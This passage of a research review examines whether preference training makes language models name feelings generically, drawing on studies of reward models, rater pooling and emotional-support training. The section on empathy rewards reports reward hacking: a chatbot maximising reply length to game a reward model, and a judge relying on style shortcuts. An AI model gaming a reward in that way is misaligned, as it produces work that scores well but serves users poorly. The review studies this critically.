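If "upset" and "humiliated" earn equal rewards, training leaves the odds between them unchanged. Typicality bias matters because it breaks such ties. When β is small, a small difference in reward produces a very large difference in probability. At β = 0.1, the same 60 per cent majority for "humiliated" would raise its share against "upset" to about 95 per cent, while a 60 per cent majority for "upset" would cut that share to about half a per cent.

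A modest difference in what raters choose can therefore lead the algorithm to make the model use a narrow word almost always or almost never. Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the KL penalty with one that makes the model's choices match the raters' proportions. GX-Chen and colleagues instead raise the rewards of good but improbable replies so that training doesn't neglect them. Both methods could keep alternatives such as "mortified" in use. But matching the raters' proportions is a strange goal when the employee has one feeling and most raters have identified it.

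### When raters read the message differently

When raters disagree, a broad word can win even if none of them likes it most. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that a reward model trained on pooled comparisons, with no information about why the raters differ, ranks replies by their average chance of being preferred to the alternatives. This is equivalent to a voting rule called the Borda count.

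Suppose a third of the raters think the employee feels humiliated, a third think angry and a third think ashamed. Each rater likes the matching word best and "upset" second, and has no preference between the other two. "Upset" then beats each narrow word in two comparisons out of three. Each narrow word wins only 44 per cent of its comparisons overall, because it wins a third of those against "upset" and half of those against the other narrow words. The reward model therefore ranks "upset" first, even though no rater likes it best.

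The common word loses its advantage as more raters recognise the same feeling. If the remaining raters split evenly between the other two readings, "humiliated" overtakes "upset" once more than 60 per cent of raters choose that reading. The threshold in the payoff example is higher, at 77 per cent, because a comparison records which reply won but not how much harm the wrong one would do. Pooling can therefore also favour a narrow word too readily. At 70 per cent agreement, "humiliated" would win the vote, although "upset" would still be the better choice under the payoffs.

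Ignoring the strength of preferences can also hurt people whose needs are unusual. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot, most of whose users are well off and slightly prefer not to read about grants for low-income students. Training would make the chatbot mention these grants less, which would badly hurt the few users who rely on that information. Similarly, if most raters mildly prefer "upset" but people who were actually humiliated strongly prefer to have that recognised, the comparisons would reflect only the majority's preference.

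### Testing the argument against finished models

The theory predicts that preference training will usually leave less variety among replies to the same message, but finished assistants aren't necessarily less varied than people. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, compared four small instruction-trained models with people by calculating how often two answers to the same question match. They divided each model's rate by the human rate, so a ratio above 1 means the model is less varied than people, and one below 1 means it is more varied, or over-dispersed.

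On three opinion surveys, three of the four models had typical ratios between 1.61 and 2.92, and the fourth was close to the human level. The researchers then compared the structure of programs that the models and people wrote for the same problems. Programs from both Gemma models were less varied than people's, while programs from both Qwen models were more varied, even though one of the Qwen models had been much less varied than people on the surveys. Further supervised fine-tuning on human answers moved the models closer to the human level, whether they had started above or below it.

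These results are evidence that finished models don't all show the same narrowing. They don't show what preference training did, because they compare the models with people, not with earlier versions of the same models. Over-dispersion also doesn't establish specificity, since an assistant that picked its emotion words at random could be more varied than people too.

Another test is whether the missing variety can be recovered without retraining. In verbalized sampling, Zhang and colleagues ask a model for several replies together with their probabilities. They reason that a model asked for one joke gives the most typical one, but when asked for several with probabilities, it gives something closer to the range it learned in pretraining. Across creative writing tasks, this increased variety by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. On poems, the 70-billion-parameter model Tulu 3 retained 24 per cent of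 its base model's variety after DPO when asked directly, and 67 per cent with verbalized sampling. Much of the variety missing from its ordinary replies was therefore still available.

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, found a similar gap when they used GPT-4o to predict the results of 100 opinion survey questions. The average error, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.46 when they asked the model to answer in the role of many different people and pooled the answers, but 0.22 when they asked it once to estimate the spread of public opinion. They also found that instruction training worsened sampling in a Mistral model whose developers describe only supervised fine-tuning, so preference training can't be the sole cause of such narrowing.

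Neither study asked models about a user's feelings, but their method would be easy to adapt. Researchers could show an assistant the two test messages about the manager and ask for five emotions the writer might feel, with a probability for each. If the assistant ranked "humiliated" first for one message and "guilty" first for the other, yet called both people "upset" in ordinary conversation, it would have kept a distinction that its replies leave out. The probabilities would also help explain why. An assistant that gave "humiliated" 50 per cent might write "upset" out of reasonable caution, but caution would be a weaker justification if it gave 95 per cent and its stated probabilities were accurate.

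## What raters and reward models favour in emotional replies

Preference training makes "humiliated" rarer relative to "upset" only if raters, or the reward model that stands in for them, score the broader word higher. Raters like the emotional replies that assistants already write, and one recent reward system explicitly rewards precise descriptions of a person's feelings. But the ratings and rewards studied so far apply mostly to whole replies, so it is hard to tell how a single emotion word affects the score.

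### How people rate replies written by AI

People usually rate supportive text by AI as more empathic than text by other people. *AI Chatbots Versus Human Healthcare Professionals* (Howcroft et al., 2025) reviewed 15 studies that compared chatbots with healthcare staff. Thirteen found significantly higher empathy ratings for the chatbot, and two, both in dermatology, favoured the humans. Data could be pooled from 13 of the 15 studies, all of which used ChatGPT with the now outdated GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. The chatbots' advantage was 0.87 standard deviations, or about two points on a ten-point scale. If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen chatbot reply would outscore a randomly chosen human one about 73 per cent of the time.

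*AI-Generated Empathy* (Ong, Goldenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that people rate a text as less empathic when they think an AI wrote it. People also prefer human empathy even when they rate the AI's words higher or would have to wait for a human to reply.

These studies compare AI replies with human ones, whereas preference training compares AI replies with each other. They show that raters like how finished assistants write, but not which features they like. Length and patience may contribute. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, Ong points out that an AI will write a long reply at 2 a.m. and never gets tired. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* suggests another explanation, that models have learned a template people like.

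*Reframing the Performance and Ethics of Empathic AI* (2026) compares the AI advantage to the "wisdom of the crowd", in which the average of many guesses beats most individual guesses. If AI replies resemble a blend of what many people would write, they could please most raters without fitting any one person especially well. Such a blend could also favour broad emotion words, though the comparison is about empathic replies in general.

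### What an onlooker can't see

Most raters in these studies judged replies to somebody else's message. A rater in that position can notice that "humiliating" suits the employee better than "upset", and so reward the more specific word. But raters who see one reply at a time can't easily penalise it for being the same as everyone else's. If four raters each saw "That sounds really hard" as the reply to a different message in the running example, all four might approve of it without knowing that the other three people had received it too.

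*Echo-N1* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) argues that people asked to rate the empathy of replies to someone else drift towards what they themselves would like to hear. The same reply may strike a reserved user as intrusive and an outgoing one as friendly. The researchers therefore used a model to infer each user's preferences from the conversation and grade replies accordingly. The conversation's original annotator then checked the results.

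Users who talk to an assistant repeatedly can notice things that a single rating doesn't capture. *From Measurement to Expertise* (Shayegani, Suh and colleagues, 2025) analysed 672 conversations between 109 people and AI assistants, on subjects from learning a skill to coping with a distressing situation. Participants said beforehand how much empathy they wanted and afterwards how much they perceived. Perceived empathy correlated at .64 with satisfaction. Common complaints were that the assistant used generic or overly formal language, repeated similar responses, offered solutions before acknowledging feelings, and became less empathic as the conversation went on.

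These complaints suggest that people tire of a stock phrase when it is repeated, though they concern generic language as a whole, not emotion words in particular. Evidence about longer relationships is scarcer. Richter and colleagues (2026) reviewed the use of chatbots in communication between doctors and patients, and found mixed results for patient satisfaction and no study that directly assessed long-term trust.

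### Preference data for emotional support

Researchers who build emotional-support models often create their own preference data, and these datasets differ in what they treat as a better reply.

Shayegani and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite the assistant's side of conversations in an empathic and an unempathic version. For distressing situations, they told it to make the empathic version highly compassionate and always use calming phrases such as "I understand how hard this can be". That phrase would suit all four people in the running example. The researchers knew that users disliked generic language, but their instructions could easily produce it. For the unempathic version, they told GPT-4o to give advice with minimal emotional support. A reward model trained on such pairs learns to score comfort above no comfort, but it learns little about whether "humiliated" is better than "upset".

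Their results also show that an empathy score can match users' opinions only loosely. After supervised fine-tuning on the empathic replies, a small Llama model's average reward for distressing situations rose from 0.27 to 0.87 on a 0-to-1 scale, but they had trained the reward model to favour the same style. A separate reward model, fitted to users' own ratings, correlated with those ratings at only .43, and GPT-4o, used as a judge, reached .37 with the best instructions they tried.

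Huang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning*, relied more on human choices. They had GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 each write the next reply in real conversations where people sought emotional support. Three annotators compared each pair of replies without knowing which models had written them, and a majority vote decided which was preferred, producing 2,800 pairs. The preferred replies averaged 76 words and the rejected ones 70, so length can't have been the main difference between most pairs.

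The team used the pairs to train a model that writes a new marking scheme for every turn of a conversation. Each scheme divides the marks among understanding the person's situation, validating their feelings and helping them move forward. Before this training, the model gave the most weight to understanding at nearly every turn. Afterwards, it gave the most weight to validation early in a conversation and to understanding from about the eighth turn. The annotators therefore seem to have rewarded validation most near the start of a conversation.

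One of the sample schemes directly penalises vagueness, and it is the clearest case in these studies of a reward for emotional specificity. It concerns a manager caught between their peers and a member of their own team. A reply that calls the situation "challenging" but doesn't "name the specific emotional toll" gets 2 out of 5. To get 4, a reply has to recognise the loneliness and pressure of the manager's position.

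However, the sample scheme came from a DeepSeek model, and human raters may not apply the same standard. Huang and colleagues tested their finished system on 166 pairs of replies not used in training. Its marking schemes favoured the reply that people had chosen in 59 per cent of pairs and the rejected reply in 29 per cent, with ties in the rest. The scheme's rule against vague words is therefore weak evidence that people reward precise ones.

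In the same study, Huang and colleagues used the marking schemes to train a small Qwen model and compared it with MICA, an earlier emotional-support model, on a test of emotional intelligence. All three judge models gave the new model higher marks for emotional reasoning but lower marks for warmth. Fifteen people with backgrounds in psychology then chose between replies from the new model, MICA and another earlier model. Leaving out ties, they picked the new model's reply 51.5 per cent of the time, about twice as often as either of the others. Raters may therefore accept a slightly less warm reply if it is better in other ways. The study doesn't show whether the improvements included more precise emotion words.

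In *ESCRAG-R1*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5-chat instead of human raters to score pairs of replies on seven measures, including emotional impact, avoidance of lecturing and how well the reply targeted the person's core problem. They kept a pair only if one reply scored at least as well as the other on all seven measures and better on at least three, which left 3,667 pairs.

This rule gives clear verdicts, but it probably removes the comparisons that matter most for specificity. If two replies were identical except that one used "upset" and the other "humiliated", they might differ in little besides how well they target the problem, so the pair would be thrown out. A reward model trained on the remaining pairs would learn from large differences in quality and few fine differences in wording. Liu and colleagues also used GPT-5-chat to evaluate their finished assistant, so any weakness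 in its judgement would affect both the training and the test.

### What happens when training pursues an empathy score

A reward model can match nearly all the verdicts in its test data and still be a poor guide during training. Zhang, Sun and colleagues found this when they built a companion chatbot from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. They wanted to reward the chatbot for both empathy and sounding human.

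The researchers first asked leading general-purpose models to judge whether a line of dialogue came from a person or a machine. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 42 per cent of the time, GPT-5 44 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.5 51 per cent, so none did noticeably better than chance. When the researchers used these models' verdicts as a reward, the score kept rising while the chatbot's output became stranger. A judge they trained for the task was right about 90 per cent of the time.

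Zhang, Sun and colleagues conclude that general models are unreliable judges of empathy as well, but their figures support this less clearly. The table shows how often each judge picked the better of two replies. The first four judges had to pick correctly with the replies in both orders, so guessing would succeed only a quarter of the time. WorldPM scores each reply separately, so its figures are not strictly comparable with the others.

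| Judge of empathy | Familiar kind of data | Replies by an unfamiliar model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, no special training | 78% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, detailed instructions | 89% | 92% |
| Specially trained judge, 8 billion parameters | 83% | 54% |
| Specially trained judge, 32 billion parameters | 93% | 69% |
| WorldPM, a reward model fine-tuned on the same data | 98% | 78% |

Gemini did well and was the best of the five on unfamiliar replies. It needed instructions thousands of tokens long, written with the help of psychologists, and its performance collapsed when the researchers shortened them. Gemini may also have had an advantage because it had helped write and grade the replies that the researchers used to build their preference data.

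WorldPM had the highest accuracy on familiar data but failed when used as the reward for training a chatbot. Within a few steps, the chatbot's replies grew to the maximum permitted length, because WorldPM gave longer replies higher scores almost regardless of their content. The better replies in its own training data had usually been longer. Comparing each reply with a good reference answer only delayed the problem, from about 3,000 training samples to about 4,000.

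Zhang, Sun and colleagues had a similar problem when they trained their own judge. When they rewarded it only for reaching the right verdict, its reward soon levelled off near the maximum, and then its accuracy on held-out data fell. The judge had learned to rely on stylistic features. Its accuracy kept improving when they also rewarded the quality of its reasoning.

Length was a shortcut because better replies in the data were usually longer. A stock phrase could become one in the same way. If the preferred replies often say "that sounds overwhelming" and the rejected ones ignore feelings, a reward model could learn to reward the phrase itself, and the chatbot would then score highly by saying it to everyone. None of these experiments tested for this, but they show that accuracy on ordinary pairs wouldn't reveal it.

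### Overuse of a few support strategies

Researchers have also studied a similar narrowing in the strategies language models use to support people. ESConv, a widely used collection of support conversations, sorts helpers' responses into eight types, such as asking questions, reflecting feelings, giving reassurance and making suggestions. Models tend to overuse some of these types and often choose one that doesn't suit the moment.

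Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Strategy Preference Bias in Emotional Support Conversation via Uncertainty Estimations*, trace this bias to pretraining. They propose that a model falls back on familiar strategies where its knowledge of what to do is weak, and that unbalanced fine-tuning data are only part of the cause. To test how well a model knows a situation, they sample several replies and count how many use the strategy that the human helper chose. After supervised fine-tuning, they train the model with the reward

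accuracy + consistency − KL penalty

for situations where at least one sampled reply was right, and

accuracy + variety − KL penalty

where none was. Variety is the entropy of the strategies in the samples, divided by its maximum, and consistency is 1 minus variety. With eight strategies, variety is 1 if the model uses them all equally often and 0 if it always uses the same one. The model therefore earns more by settling on an answer when it has some idea of the right one, and by trying alternatives when it has none. Zhou and colleagues report that this outperformed the methods they compared it with on two datasets.

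The reward, as well as pretraining, affects how a model replies. MICA mostly paraphrased what users had said. When Huang and colleagues replaced its reward with their changing marking schemes, the resulting model asked more questions and more often offered a new way to see the situation.

A balanced mix of strategies doesn't make a reply specific, though. "You're upset" and "you felt humiliated" both count as reflecting feelings, so a model could use all eight strategies in ideal proportions and still name every emotion vaguely. Zhou and colleagues' reward could be adapted to emotion words. Unlike a simple bonus for variety, it wouldn't penalise an assistant that always gives the humiliated employee the right word.

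### An audit of the emotion word

None of the studies of reward models and preference data in this section scored pairs of replies that differ only in the emotion word. Such a test would take little compute, because it needs no training. Researchers could take the two test messages about the manager, write the reply "It sounds like that left you feeling ___" and fill the gap with "upset", "humiliated" or "guilty". A reward model would score all six combinations of message and reply. Researchers would repeat this with many messages, several sentence frames and several words for each emotion, including mild and strong ones, so that they could tell a preference for precise words from a preference for intense ones.

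The table gives invented scores for two reward models.

| Reward model | Message | "upset" | "humiliated" | "guilty" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | Colleagues laughed | 1.0 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| X | A colleague took the blame | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| Y | Colleagues laughed | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| Y | A colleague took the blame | 2.0 | 0.4 | 1.4 |

Both models distinguish humiliation from guilt equally well, scoring "humiliated" 1.4 points above "guilty" after the first message and 1.0 below it after the second. But X scores the right narrow word above "upset" for both messages, while Y scores it below. Training would magnify this difference. With a KL weight (β) of 0.1 and no other influences, training on X's scores would multiply the odds of "humiliated" against "upset" for the first employee by about 400, while training on Y's would cut them to about a fiftieth of their original value.

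A result like X's would count against the idea that preference training favours generic labels, at least for assistants trained with that reward model. A result like Y's would be strong evidence for it if independent readers agreed on what each employee felt. If "upset" scored higher only when readers disagreed about the feeling, the model would be rewarding reasonable caution. If "humiliated" scored higher after both messages, the model would be rewarding a striking word whether or not it fitted. If the scores barely changed with the word, they would neither encourage nor discourage specific words, and the assistant's choice would depend mainly on its earlier training.

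The audit should include reward models for general assistants, since the specialised ones described here may have learned different standards. Christian and colleagues found that many reward models score common words higher, which makes a result like Y's plausible.

Asking people to judge the same pairs would show where any bias comes from. If human raters chose "humiliated" but the reward model scored "upset" higher, the bias would come from the reward model. If the raters chose "upset" but people who had been through the situation chose "humiliated", it would come from using onlookers as raters. The test could also show people five replies in a row from the same assistant, to see whether a broad word that seems kind at first still seems kind after repeated use.

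## How replies change from one training stage to the next

An audit of reward models would show what preference training encourages, but researchers find out what it changes by comparing versions of the same model saved before and after each stage. In most of these comparisons, replies to the same prompt become more alike, and in several, strong emotion becomes rarer. These changes don't always come from preference training, and none of the comparisons measured whether the emotion word in a reply depends on what the person feels.

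### Where Olmo 3 loses its variety

Early studies disagreed about which training stage makes replies less varied. Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF makes them less varied than SFT does. Karouzos and colleagues summarise the other results: O'Mahony and colleagues (2024) attributed the loss of variety on creative tasks to the reward step, Peeperkorn and colleagues (2025) attributed the loss in stories to DPO, and Dang and colleagues (2025) attributed the loss in reasoning to SFT. None of these studies separated the training method from the training data.

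To separate them, Karouzos and colleagues compared 13 versions of Olmo 3, all with 7 billion parameters and built from the same base model. They sampled 16 replies to each prompt on 15 tasks, from summarising and coding to writing stories and discussing contested values. The Think models write out their reasoning before they answer, while the Instruct models answer directly. The RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, without SFT or DPO. The table shows the change in variety of meaning at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's variety, averaged over the 15 tasks.

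| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | (skipped) | (skipped) | −7 | 93 |

The Think and Instruct lines went through the same kinds of training and ended with similar variety in their replies, but they lost variety at different stages. DPO removed about 37 per cent of the variety that remained after SFT in Instruct, and 11 per cent in Think. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this difference to the SFT data. The 2.3 million examples for Think came from only two other models, so Think learned a narrow style early and DPO had little variety left to remove. The examples for Instruct came from a wider range of sources.

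The SFT figures are hard to compare because the developers started Instruct from Think after SFT rather than from the base model. The 38 per cent loss therefore combines a steep fall with a partial recovery. The DPO figures are easier to interpret, since each compares a model with its immediate predecessor. However, DPO slightly increased the variety of the Think models on three maths and coding tasks.

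The RL-Zero models kept more variety but solved 50 to 61 per cent of a set of school maths problems at the first attempt, compared with 93 per cent for the finished Think model. In story-writing, the Think line's wording became more varied while its meaning became less varied. A judge model still rated the finished models' stories above the base model's more than 97 per cent of the time.

The share of the lost variety that consisted of mistakes varied widely by task. When the researchers looked only at correct answers, 83 per cent of the drop in variety remained on a test of following exact instructions, but less than 10 per cent remained on one coding test.

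Making the Think models answer without reasoning didn't bring the variety back, and Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes made when a model is used can't fix the problem alone. But verbalized sampling recovered much of the variety that another model had lost, so the result may depend on the kind of change.

None of the 15 tasks measured emotional specificity, and replies can become less varied without becoming less emotionally specific. *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025) tested Olmo 3 models and found that they already drew sharp boundaries between emotion concepts before supervised fine-tuning, and that later training did not change those boundaries.

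### Emotion in stories

The closest evidence about emotion at successive training stages comes from fiction. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave four versions of a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model the openings of short stories and compared the models' continuations with the original ones. The versions were the base model and the models after SFT, after DPO and after a final stage of reinforcement learning. A classifier assigned each sentence one of 28 emotion labels, which the researchers grouped into families. The classifier and human annotators agreed fairly well on the family (a kappa of 0.68).

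The table gives the approximate percentage of sentences in each family for stories from *The New Yorker*. The last column is what remains after subtracting the others.

| Writer | Conflict | Surprise and curiosity | Neutral | Other emotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 47 | 33 | 13 | 7 |
| Human authors | 20 | 21 | 29 | 30 |
| Final model | 7.5 | 13 | 45 | 34.5 |

The base model wrote far more conflict than the human authors did, and the final model wrote far less. Li and colleagues call this flattening and report that successive training stages moved the model in the same direction. Finished versions of Qwen, Llama and Gemma models also wrote fewer sentences of conflict or surprise than their base versions.

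But sadness and warmth stayed fairly stable after SFT, and the last column suggests that emotions other than conflict and surprise took up a much larger share of the final model's sentences than of the base model's. This shift from conflict to other feelings is a change in tone, and it doesn't necessarily mean the model became worse at telling feelings apart.

The step from base model to SFT also combines a change in training with a change in prompt format. The base model received only the story's opening, whereas the later versions received an instruction, in a chat format, to continue it. The format stayed the same from SFT onwards, so comparisons between those stages are more reliable. One of them suggests that DPO reduces variation in style. When each model continued the same opening five times, the variation was 83 per cent of the base model's after SFT and about 40 per cent after DPO,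 with little change after that.

Another result from Li and colleagues is closer to a measure of specificity, because it concerns how much the output depends on the input. In the human continuations, sentences of conflict or surprise made up about 41 per cent of the *New Yorker* stories but 23 to 26 per cent of two collections of non-professional fiction. The gap between the collections with the highest and lowest shares was 17.8 percentage points for the human writers and 3.3 for the final model. The emotional charge of the model's writing therefore depended little on the kind of story it was continuing, much as an unspecific reply depends little on the user's feeling. However, this result compares the final model with people rather than with its own earlier versions, so it doesn't show that preference training caused the difference.

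Li and colleagues also cite Hamilton and Mimno (2026), who traced the recurring names, settings and professions in models' stories to preference data rather than pretraining text. A stock emotion word could spread the same way.

### Sentiment in summaries

In *Why Summaries Turn Neutral*, Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar loss of feeling in summaries of Reddit posts and news articles. They trained Llama and Mistral models with SFT, then with either DPO or proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm for the reinforcement-learning step of RLHF. A classifier scored how positive or negative each summary was. A low variance in these scores means that the summaries differed little in sentiment and that most were close to neutral.

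| Training | Weight of the KL penalty (β) | Sentiment variance | Change from SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | none | 0.210 | |
| DPO | 0.1 | 0.168 | −20% |
| DPO | 0.2 | 0.152 | −28% |
| DPO | 0.5 | 0.141 | −33% |
| PPO | 0.05 | 0.184 | −12% |
| PPO | 0.1 | 0.121 | −42% |
| PPO | 0.2 | 0.073 | −65% |

All six preference-trained versions had lower variance than the SFT version. Three annotators who looked at 50 pairs of summaries also found the RLHF summaries more neutral, giving them an average expressiveness score of 2.1, compared with 3.4 for the SFT summaries.

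The researchers' explanation is much less convincing. They blame the KL penalty, but a heavier penalty should keep the summaries closer to the SFT summaries, and an extremely heavy one should leave the variance at 0.210. In the table, the variance under both methods instead falls further as the penalty grows. To fit the usual theory, the variance would have to drop by two-thirds under a fairly heavy penalty and then recover as the penalty became lighter. That is possible, but an error in the code or the labels, or some other difference between the training runs, seems at least as likely.

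Krasitskii and colleagues also say that the KL penalty accounts for about 82 per cent of the negative influence on emotional words. Their table doesn't support this, because the positive and negative shares add up to 100 per cent separately for each part of the training objective. The table shows that 82 per cent of the KL penalty's own influence was negative, compared with 75 per cent for a step in PPO that limits the size of updates and 58 per cent for the reward. These figures don't show how much of the total negative influence came from each part.

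The results for their proposed remedy have a similar problem. When they relaxed the KL penalty on emotional words, the variance rose from 0.121 to 0.158, or to 0.167 with a stronger version. They describe these as reductions in drift of 18.2 and 21.7 per cent. But training had lowered the variance by 0.089, so the two versions recovered 42 and 52 per cent of the loss. Dividing the improvements by the SFT variance instead gives 17.6 and 21.9 per cent, which are close to the stated figures but don't match them.

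*Multilingual Sentiment-Aware Text Summarization* (2026), by the same team, reports variances of 0.58, 0.51 and 0.44 for the same three PPO settings and attributes 62 per cent of the suppression to the KL penalty. This paper defines variance within a single text instead of across a dataset, which could explain the larger numbers, but it also repeats 0.121 in another table. Given the annotators' ratings, preference training probably did make the summaries more neutral, but the size and cause of the effect remain uncertain.

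Even a reliable figure would be weak evidence about specificity. "She felt guilty" and "she felt humiliated" could receive the same negative score, so a model could confuse the two in every summary without changing the variance.

### Asking for a strong emotion and getting a mild one

Another way to test for flatness is to ask a model for a particular emotion and measure what it produces. Kim and Khalid (2026), in *You Can't Prefer Emotions You Don't Sample*, used DPO to train Llama 3.1 8B to write replies with a requested valence and arousal, each on a scale from −1 to 1. For each request, they sampled several replies, measured the emotion in each with a separate model, and treated replies closer to the request as preferred.

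They then varied the request from −1 to 1 and calculated the gain, which is the slope of the line relating the emotion achieved to the emotion requested:

gain = change in achieved emotion / change in requested emotion

A gain of 1 means the reply changes as much as the request does, and a gain of 0 means the reply does not change with the request. The gain was 0.26 for valence and 0.13 for arousal. When the request was for the most positive tone possible, a valence of 1, the replies had an average valence of about 0.19.

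The requested and achieved valence nevertheless had a correlation of .94. The achieved valence reliably moved in the requested direction, but not far enough. A correlation does not show this flatness because it measures only how consistently two quantities move together, not how far.

Kim and Khalid trace the problem to the replies available to DPO. The most extreme reply sampled for each prompt had an average valence of only about 0.22 in either direction, so there was rarely a strongly emotional reply to prefer. Training on requests spread evenly across the scale raised the valence gain to 0.33. Also sampling more replies for each request, at a higher temperature (which makes a model choose less probable words more often), raised the gain to 0.40, and to 0.44 in a Qwen model. Arousal barely improved in Llama (0.14) and varied widely between training runs.

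These results can't show which training stage made the replies flat. Kim and Khalid started from a model that had already been instruction-trained, and they measured the gain only after their own DPO. The flatness could have come from the base model, the earlier training, their DPO or any combination of these.

The study also concerns intensity, not specificity, but the proposed mechanism could apply to specific words too. In the earlier five-word example, the base model chose "humiliated" 12 per cent of the time. At that rate, the word would appear in at least one of two sampled replies 23 per cent of the time, and in at least one of 16 replies 87 per cent of the time. Raters can't reward "humiliated" if they never see it, even if they would have liked it. Developers can avoid this limit by also showing raters replies written by people or other models.

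### Training a model to stay calm

Preference training can greatly change how a model expresses emotion, even with very little data. *Gemma Needs Help* tested models by giving them puzzles and questions, then repeatedly telling them that their answers were wrong. A judge model scored the frustration in each response from 0 to 10. Google's Gemma 3 27B scored 5 or more in 35 per cent of its responses, some of which became strings of apologies and sad faces.

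The team then used DPO to train the model on 280 pairs of responses to number puzzles, with one calm and one frustrated response in each pair. Afterwards, only 0.3 per cent of responses scored 5 or more. Frustration also fell on questions in words, which the training pairs had not included. Supervised fine-tuning on 650 calm responses had not reduced the frustration.

The calmer Gemma model did no worse on EmoBench, a test of how well models understand emotions and apply that understanding, so DPO can greatly reduce the emotion a model expresses as its own without an obvious loss of emotional understanding. The researchers didn't test whether the model also described other people's feelings less precisely.

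The same study compared base models with their finished versions. The full course of assistant training made Gemma more prone to frustration but made Qwen and OLMo less so, although the three base models were fairly similar. When continuing a response that opened neutrally, the finished Gemma expressed strong frustration in 6 per cent of continuations, compared with 2 per cent for its base model and none for the finished Qwen and OLMo. The emotional effect of this training therefore seems to depend on what each developer rewards or demonstrates, and not on a general tendency of training to flatten emotion.

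### Tests on emotional-support replies

Several teams have compared support models before and after preference training, or with and without it. None measured how often the reply named the right feeling, but some measured something close enough to be useful.

In *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue*, Zhan, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train two small Qwen models, with a reward model trained on more than 36,000 preference pairs from counselling conversations. They tested the models on 315 turns from 50 support conversations. A judge model rated the replies from 1 to 5, and a classifier recorded which of ten tactics each reply used, such as validating feelings, asking questions or giving advice.

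| Measure | 1.7 billion parameters, before | After | 4 billion parameters, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall empathy | 3.60 | 4.42 | 3.75 | 4.62 |
| Showing understanding | 2.50 | 3.14 | 3.20 | 4.05 |
| Words per reply | 70 | 199 | 75 | 205 |
| Tactics per reply | 4.5 | 6.4 | 4.7 | 6.6 |
| Chance that a tactic recurs next turn | 51% | 65% | 57% | 67% |

The trained models scored higher for empathy and also repeated their tactics more, but much of the repetition may come from their longer replies, which use more tactics. A reply that uses 6.4 of the ten tactics would repeat any given tactic from the previous turn about 64 per cent of the time even if the two turns were unrelated. The trained models repeated tactics at close to that rate, while the untrained models repeated them somewhat more often than chance would predict for their shorter replies.

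Raising empathy scores does not have to make replies more repetitive either. When Zhan and colleagues added a reward for using different tactics from the previous turn, the larger model's repetition fell to 42 per cent and its empathy score rose slightly further, to 4.67. But "that's hard" and "that's humiliating" can count as the same tactic, as with the eight support strategies discussed earlier. The higher scores for understanding are a slight reason to doubt that the replies became less specific, but the judge may have been responding to the length of the replies.

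The most direct comparison of SFT with DPO on emotional language found little difference. Chandra, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning with Lived Experience*, trained three small models to answer Reddit posts about mental health. They scored how closely each reply matched a summary of the post's comments across eight categories of emotional and tonal words, with lower scores meaning a closer match.

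| Model | Before this training | After SFT | After SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 2.73 | 2.80 | 2.78 |
| Gemma | 3.23 | 2.79 | 2.94 |
| MediPhi | 2.76 | 2.65 | 2.73 |

Adding DPO changed the average score by at most 0.15, while scores typically varied by more than 4 points from post to post. This is some evidence against a large effect of DPO on emotional vocabulary, but weak evidence about fine distinctions, because eight broad categories would miss most of them. The models could also learn little about such distinctions from the preference pairs, because GPT-4.1 wrote the rejected replies to be bad in obvious ways, such as dismissing the person's feelings or being inappropriately cheerful. All three models had been through instruction training before DPO, so any earlier loss would already be present in the first column.

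The clearest hint of a drift towards generic comfort comes from *RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025), which trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model in conversations with simulated users. Another language model played each user and kept a running score of how that user felt, and the final score was the reward. On a test with similar simulated users, the model's average score rose from 13.3 to 79.2 out of 100 when it had to write out its thoughts before each reply, and to 61.7 when it didn't.

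The researchers' impression, which they did not measure, was that models trained without the thinking step tended to settle on safe, generic replies such as "I'm here for you" and "You're not alone". If it is right, a score for how users feel can more than quadruple while the replies become less specific. It also suggests that having models write out their thoughts first may help, since the models that did so avoided the problem under the same kind of reward. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PEER*, likewise warn that reinforcement learning can make support replies more repetitive. They lowered the reward for replies that closely resembled one another or the conversation so far.

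Other results suggest the opposite. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026) tested whether advice still serves a user's goal when the user is also distressed. In one set of cases, a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model failed 52.3 per cent of the time both as a base model and after SFT, but only 13.8 per cent of the time after DPO, so preference training made its advice fit the user's goal better. In *PanicToCalm* (2025), a counselling model trained with DPO told a panicking user to "inhale deeply through your nose", where the SFT version had suggested "try breathing". However, the researchers chose these examples from conversations that were similar but not identical. The DPO model's instruction is also more concrete but no more specific to the user, since it would suit almost anyone having a panic attack.

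Empathy ratings alone can't show whether preference training makes assistants lose fine emotional distinctions. In *The Thinking Therapist* (2025), therapy models trained with a preference method called ORPO averaged 5.76 for empathy, compared with 4.72 for models trained only with SFT. But in a test of counselling replies in *LLUMI* (2026), a small support model trained with DPO had the second-highest empathy score (4.83) while scoring 0.74 points below Llama 3.3 70B for specificity. The models' difference in size could explain that gap, and without a score from before DPO there is no way to tell whether the training widened it.

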